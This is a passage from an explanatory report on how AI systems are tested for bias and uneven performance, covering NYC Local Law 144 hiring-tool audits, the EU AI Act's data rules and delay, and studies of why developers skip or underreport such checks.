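To measure that, evaluators can translate questions with known answers into each dialect or language, have native speakers check the translations, and report accuracy separately for each. Two versions of a question form a pair, so McNemar's test works here too, where b and c are the numbers of questions the model gets right only in the first version and only in the second. Translation errors can lower the score, and translated questions may not resemble what speakers actually ask, so it helps to add questions that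 speakers wrote themselves, although these don't form pairs.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that models associate Straattaal, a Dutch urban dialect, with names common among people with a migration background. The association was strongest in larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1. It may partly reflect knowledge of who speaks the dialect, and it does not show that speakers get worse answers.

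A score averaged across languages can hide a gap between them. Anthropic tested how Claude Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests in seven languages and reported that, without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses overall were harmless. This overall rate does not show whether the model did worse in any one language.

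## Bias audits required by law

In most places, companies decide for themselves whether to test their software for bias. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was one of the first laws to require such a test. It applies to tools that help choose whom to hire or promote. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of hiring software to look for bias from December 2027.

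### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that replaces or substantially assists human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. The law therefore covers a test score weighted at 40% alongside two interviews weighted at 30% each, but not a score weighted equally with each of two interviews.

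The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In slides for auditors, DCWP explained that the law applies to jobs in the city, and to fully remote jobs if the employer's only office is there.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

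The auditor calculates the share of applicants who advance in each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants.

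Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. Readers often judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb".

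The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of group. In a group of 25 people, the measured rate will fall below 40% about 11% of the time, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a large group with a rate of 50%. A full audit has 23 groups (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations), so an occasional low ratio for a small group is weak evidence of bias. The rule can also be satisfied when chance would almost never explain the gap. For example, rates of 50% and 45% in two groups of 10,000 people give a passing ratio of 0.9.

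### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had to search company websites for hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, but not all such software falls under the law.

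At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group advanced at less than four fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern. Gerchick and colleagues identified four problems that make all these ratios hard to interpret.

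Some demographic data was missing in 83% of the audits. The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the auditor only has to state how many there are. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose sex and race were known.

Even a small number can matter. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If those 10 were men and the other 20 were women, then

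men: (50 + 10) / (100 + 10) = 54.5%

women: 42 / (100 + 20) = 35.0%

impact ratio for women = 35.0 / 54.5 = 0.64

If instead the 10 were women and the other 20 were men, 47.3% of women and 41.7% of men would advance, and the lower ratio would be 0.88, for men. With data missing for 13% of the applicants, an auditor cannot tell which sex the tool favours.

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published audits. To find the lowest possible ratio for a group, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it and that none of them advanced. In the example, this would give women a ratio of (42/130)/0.50, or 0.65. By this method, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of characteristics as the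 others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages describe how low the ratios could be and don't measure how many tools are biased.

The law lets an auditor combine results from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer advances 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, while another with a stricter cut-off advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The pooled ratio of women's to men's advancement rates is 0.97, but the second employer's ratio is 0.5. An employer can also rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had so many identical figures that Gerchick and colleagues think they probably share the same underlying analyses.

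**Test data** means any data that does not come from an employer's actual use of the tool. The law allows it when there are too few real results for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used it, and another 9% were unclear about the kind of data used. In some cases, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group roughly the same selection rate, so the ratios would look good whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

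**Metrics that do not match use** are most obvious for tools that give scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio, which compares the shares of women and men above the median, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates, which matters more to applicants, is 5/15, or 0.33. Auditors also test each tool separately, although applicants often have to get past several tools and a human recruiter.

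Many audits also contained mistakes. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition. This usually happened because the auditor had left the group with the highest rate out of the comparison. The law also requires the date the employer first used the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it. Some auditors and vendors still made strong claims. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

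### Why missing audits prove little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but others may use no such tool or may have concluded that theirs falls outside the definition, since the law leaves that judgement largely to them. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

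The same uncertainty affects repeat audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the annual audit, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

### How the city has enforced the law

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to find violations of this law because an applicant whose employer posts no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's commissioner at the time told the City Council that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. Mayuga added that there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach".

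In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

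Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies posted the results. Both authors write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that needed an audit and never published one.

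DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all 17 potential problems, though it may look into some. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, observe that structured reviews often reveal violations that individual complaints do not. If so, DCWP rejected some of the most useful recommendations.

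Enforcement may still become stricter under Samuel Levine, who took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, the city does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144 as of December 2026.

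### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine it for likely biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Unlike Local Law 144, the article therefore addresses two problems discussed in earlier sections, unrepresentative test data and wrong labels.

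| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Employers and employment agencies | Developers of high-risk systems |
| Main duty | Independent comparison of selection rates | Checks on data quality and bias |
| Characteristics covered | Sex, race and ethnicity | All those protected by EU discrimination law |
| Public results | Summary on the employer's website | None required |
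| Passing threshold | None | None |
| Applies to hiring tools | Since July 2023 | From 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. As of December 2026, developers therefore have no legal duty to comply with Article 10.

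The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards, which would give developers who follow them a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the others. Until those are finished, developers have little official guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative".

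The Omnibus may make it easier to deal with missing demographic data. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as race, health and sexual orientation, which evaluators need to compare groups. The new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use such information to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but it does not oblige any of them to test for bias, and applicants can still decline to reveal their race.

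### Whether mandated audits are worthwhile

The research institute Data & Society argues for such laws in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, emphasising that Local Law 144 makes employers account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial face classifiers on their own photos, but outsiders can rarely find out which applicants a company's hiring tool rejected. Real selection rates can also reveal disparities that paired tests miss, such as those caused by penalising career breaks. Gerchick and colleagues needed the published figures to show how weak many of the audits are.

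Critics argue that the audits check too little and that employers can use them to make a tool look fair. The law leaves out age and disability, for example, and an impact ratio does not show whether a tool chose the best candidates. The employer or vendor usually pays the auditor and supplies the data, so it may be able to choose data that produces good ratios.

The lack of a threshold is easier to defend. A strict limit of 0.8 would punish some employers for chance results in small groups and give all employers a stronger reason to pool data or use test data. It would also treat every difference in selection rates as the tool's fault, even if applicants' qualifications differed.

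The weaknesses in the data are harder to excuse because several would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard machine-readable format, permanent copies of old audits and coverage of more groups. It would also make sense to require each employer to report its own results separately, using its actual cut-off, and to give the highest and lowest ratios possible given the missing data.

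## Why these steps are skipped or given little weight

Outside the few areas covered by law, developers and researchers decide which checks to run and which results to publish. Their papers and reports often leave out even simple checks, such as a confidence interval or separate results for men and women. In interviews, people who build AI systems give many reasons for this, some of which can be checked against figures from published studies.

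### How often the checks are missing

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 31 (16%) reported whether differences were statistically significant and 26 (13%) gave error bars or something similar. Most (90%) used test data from the same source as the training data, and only 27% used data from elsewhere. Few papers reported separate results for groups, and none analysed fairness. These figures describe research habits before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what companies do now.

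In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the reports that developers published with 186 language models and similar systems on seven topics, including bias, unequal performance between groups and privacy. A report got 0 on a topic it left out and 3 if it described an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while reports by outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

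That comparison favors outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside work by searching for it topic by topic, so nearly all of it contains an evaluation, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it omitted. The gap is good evidence that outsiders describe their tests in more detail, but it only weakly supports the claim that they test any given model more reliably.

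Developers have also been reporting on bias in less detail. The quarterly scores average 0.94 for models released in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. New developers entering the sample may explain part of the drop, but Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for Llama 2 and only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The score rose to 1.09 in the final quarter, though that quarter included only 11 models.

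Medical devices have a longer record because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. The summaries for only 60 devices (8.7%) gave separate results by sex, age, race or another characteristic, and 17 gave them by race or ethnicity.

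Even the demographic make-up of the test group often goes unreported. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which the race or ethnicity of test groups was reported for 3.6% of 692 devices. They found that it was reported for 15.5% of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

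All these studies count published checks, and developers may have run others that they didn't report. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which relies on public registries, acknowledges that manufacturers may have validated devices internally without disclosing it. An undisclosed test is little more useful than no test to a hospital choosing a device, but the two problems need different remedies, because a duty to publish is enough only if the company has already tested the device.

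### What interviews can and cannot prove

Much of the evidence on why these steps are skipped comes from interviews. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews held in 2020 with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who used AI for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in one project. One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed its predictions, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data.

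The 92% is not a reliable estimate of how many AI projects have such problems, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts, and people who had experienced these problems may have been more willing to take part. The figure could also be too low for the projects in the study, since participants could not report problems they had not noticed, and some cascades took two or three years to surface. Interviews can show that a problem occurs and how it develops, but not how common it is or whether removing a supposed cause would lead to more checking.

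Watching people work avoids some of these weaknesses. In *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), 18 practitioners judged whether a fictional model that recognises rooms for blind people was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults. One was that the model had been trained on polished photos from the web, but its users would take ordinary pictures at home. Only two participants worried about how the model would handle such differences. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or long experience in computer vision discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them.

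Almost nobody mentioned the specialised tools that researchers have developed for finding failures, except for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. This was a one-hour exercise with an invented model, and the participants might have been more careful with a real one. Still, it suggests that some checks are missing because people don't think of them. One possible reason, according to Sambasivan and colleagues, is that AI courses mostly use small, clean datasets and rarely teach students how to collect or check data.

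### Rewards and habits

The practitioners in the 2020 interviews said that new models bring publications, citations and jobs, while work on data is hard to track and earns little recognition. Conflicting rewards, typically between AI teams and the partners who collected their data, had set off a cascade for 32.1% of them. Messy real-world conditions (54.7%) and a lack of expertise in the application field (43.4%) were more common triggers. Conflicting rewards were a much less common trigger in the United States (12.5%) than in the African countries (57.1%), but those groups had only 16 and 14 people.

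Differences between research fields are better evidence that habits matter. None of the 73 papers that Hutchinson and colleagues read from CVPR, a computer vision conference, reported statistical significance, compared with 7 of 25 from a medical imaging conference and 24 of 97 from a language conference. A basic significance test takes about as little work in each field, so the work involved is unlikely to explain the difference.

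The purpose of research papers explains some of the other gaps. Most papers try to show that one way of training models is better than another, and a test set from the same source as the training data is often good enough for that. Such a test doesn't show whether the model will work on a particular hospital's patients, which becomes a problem when companies copy the same methods to decide whether a product is ready. Researchers also get less reward for criticism than for a new model, and criticism can be hard to publish, as the biologists who checked the enzyme predictions found.

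### Cost and expert time

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, ten of whom described practical obstacles to testing. Specialists are expensive to recruit, and colleagues asked to rate outputs find the work boring. In Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with model developers, a participant from a nonprofit mentioned a lack of research staff. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data.

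The time required convincingly explains why some steps are skipped. Relabelling a medical test set takes doctors many hours, and collecting enough cases from a small group can take years. Among FDA-cleared devices that reported a sample size, the median was 300, so a group that makes up 10% of patients would typically have about 30 people in the test. But time can't explain why a paper lacks a confidence interval, which takes one line of code to compute.

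### Missing information about patients

Bissoto and colleagues point out that the patient information needed to compare groups takes staff time to collect, and that privacy concerns limit what hospitals can record. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology, which makes it possible to test how much these obstacles explain why such comparisons are skipped. The table's comparison by sex leaves out studies of organs such as the prostate.

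| What the study reported | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers of patients by group | 87 | 500 |
| Numbers of patients, but no separate results | 307 | 37 |
| Numbers of patients and separate results | 59 | 8 |

Missing information could explain nearly all the gaps for race, though some of the 500 studies may have had the information and left it out. It explains few of the gaps for sex, because in 307 studies the researchers knew how many men and women they had tested but did not publish separate results.

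Some of these studies may have had too few patients to measure accuracy separately for men and women. Walston and colleagues calculated that, at a sensitivity of 90%, a study needs about 139 people of each sex with tuberculosis to measure sensitivity, the share of cases the software finds, to within 5 percentage points for each sex. If one in ten patients has the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in all, and one such study had 1,232. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small. Small numbers are a good reason not to draw conclusions about men and women from one study, but the researchers could still have published the counts for each sex.

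### Unclear responsibility

Balayn and colleagues asked their participants when they would consider the room-recognition model good enough. One wanted at least 95% accuracy, because blind people's safety was at stake. Another wanted as much accuracy as possible, and others would have left the decision to the client or to experts in the field. None had a precise way to weigh one kind of failure against another.

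Ten of the 19 practitioners in the 2026 study struggled to agree with colleagues on what their tests were for. One team settled on measuring "groundedness" (whether a chatbot's answers are supported by the documents it retrieved) because its members objected to it least. The participant who described this then got no answer when they asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the score was bad.

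If a team hasn't decided what score is unacceptable, no result can stop a release. Testing then has no effect on the decision, so it is easy to postpone. The interviews make this plausible, but none of the studies compares such teams with teams in which one person has the authority to delay a launch.

### Results that do not say what to fix

In the same interviews, 17 of 19 practitioners had collected test results but did not know how to turn them into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". The gap has two main causes.

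One reason is that feedback can be too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tried a training chatbot found it patronising, which had not occurred to its developers. They accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

The other reason is that a product has many parts that affect each other. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is not much help unless you know what caused it. A low score may come from the model, the instructions, the search for relevant documents or a combination of these, and finding out which may take a new set of tests.

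Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying the product informally and relying on their impressions. Earlier researchers treated such habits as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that they are necessary because the systems' outputs vary and often have no single right answer. Their argument is convincing for the early stages, when a team does not yet know what to measure. But informal checks can't replace counting failures, because a few tries will usually miss a rare one.

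### Legal and commercial risk

If a company looks for bias and finds it, the finding could hurt sales or turn up in a lawsuit. Some developers described this kind of caution to Reuel and colleagues. One said their company downplays its work on bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often take place only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation.

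Fear of bad publicity can also lead to more testing. Interviewees said it is why companies test heavily for offensive content. Release reports from the first three quarters of 2025 are consistent with this, averaging 0.81 out of 3 on sensitive content and 0.57 on bias. An unequal error rate is harder for outsiders to notice than an insult, so it creates less pressure to test.

The radiology studies provide no evidence that companies suppress unfavourable comparisons. Manufacturer-sponsored studies had almost the same odds of reporting results by group as other studies (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.92). But the interval is wide, so sponsorship could still halve the odds or nearly double them. The review also could not include studies that companies chose not to publish.

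### Release schedules

Several practitioners blamed deadlines. One told van der Maden and colleagues that when tests reveal problems late in development, everyone decides to launch anyway and deal with them later, and then nobody pays for the repairs. Another said some teams launch without evaluating at all. Sambasivan and colleagues also heard about pressure to move fast and developers who tuned a model to do well in a client demonstration.

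These accounts are credible, but they don't show how much difference more time would make. It is also more comfortable to blame a deadline than to admit a lack of interest. The radiology studies tested commercial products, many of them probably already on sale, so the researchers had no launch to meet, yet 86% of the studies did not report both group sizes and separate results for each group. Deadlines probably matter more for checks that take weeks, such as an expert review of labels, than for splitting existing results by group.

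### When it makes sense to skip a check

Some checks cost more than they are worth. A simple way to judge this is

expected benefit = p × r × L − c

where p is the chance that the check finds a serious problem, r is the chance that the team then fixes it, L is the loss this prevents and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a label audit costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a problem that would cause $500,000 of damage. If the team would fix the problem 80% of the time, the audit prevents an average of $40,000 in damage and is worth doing. If the team would fix it only 20% of the time, the audit prevents $10,000 and is a waste of money. So a team that cannot act on its results has a rational reason to stop testing, although it would do better to learn how to act on them.

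The formula also shows why a company may skip a check that is worthwhile overall. If customers or patients bear 70% of the damage, an audit that prevents $40,000 of damage saves the company only $12,000, which is less than the audit costs. This is the main argument for requiring such checks by law. The argument does not apply to a tool that suggests titles for holiday photos, because its mistakes do little harm.

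Low reporting scores can also make the leading laboratories look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues collected their data in 2025 and covered only seven social topics. They left out joint tests with outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those tests concern other risks, such as biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much of the work described earlier, including audits of coding benchmarks and comparisons of predicted and actual failure rates. Many smaller companies build on these laboratories' models, but the laboratories' tests do not cover the instructions, documents and users that a smaller company adds.

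Automated tools such as Auto Benchmark Audit are also reducing the effort of checking, although people still have to review what the tools flag. These tools lower c in the formula but don't change r, so they help most where somebody is ready to act on the results.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The clearest improvement came after the FDA recommended more transparency about AI devices and more monitoring for bias in 2021. The share of summaries with results by group rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for those cleared from 2021 on. Growing public concern about biased algorithms may also have contributed. The share that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, so the improvement was not part of a general move towards openness.

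Published radiology studies show no clear improvement in reporting results by group. The odds that a study did so rose by an estimated 3.9% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. Over five years, that interval compounds to a range from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about four fifths. The contrast with the FDA summaries suggests that a regulator's request has more effect than general calls for better reporting, but the two studies covered different documents and periods.

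A legal duty should work better than a recommendation, but only if someone enforces it. New York's experience with hiring software shows that an unenforced duty may achieve little.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to change what researchers are rewarded for by opening a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track lets researchers build a career on such work, but it doesn't require others to check their own data. Corrections are also hard to publish, and a track for critiques of published papers would address that.

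Reuel and colleagues suggest reducing the fear of bad findings by legally protecting companies that report problems in good faith and by using standard templates that make reports comparable. The protection would need limits, or companies could use it to avoid liability for problems they knew about but didn't fix.

Teams can narrow the results-actionability gap themselves. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' 2026 study lists what must not happen, turns each item into a requirement and links every test to a requirement, so the team knows which requirement the product has missed when a test fails. Another asks a judge model for examples of weak passages instead of a number. Like the search for failure modes, both methods direct attention to a particular kind of case. The researchers did not measure whether products improved as a result.

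Where researchers have already recorded the counts for every group, publishing them would take almost no extra work, however small the groups. Reviewers could then combine studies that tested the same version of the software with the same threshold on similar patients. For example, five tuberculosis studies with 30 infected women each are too small separately, but together they include 150, more than the 139 needed.
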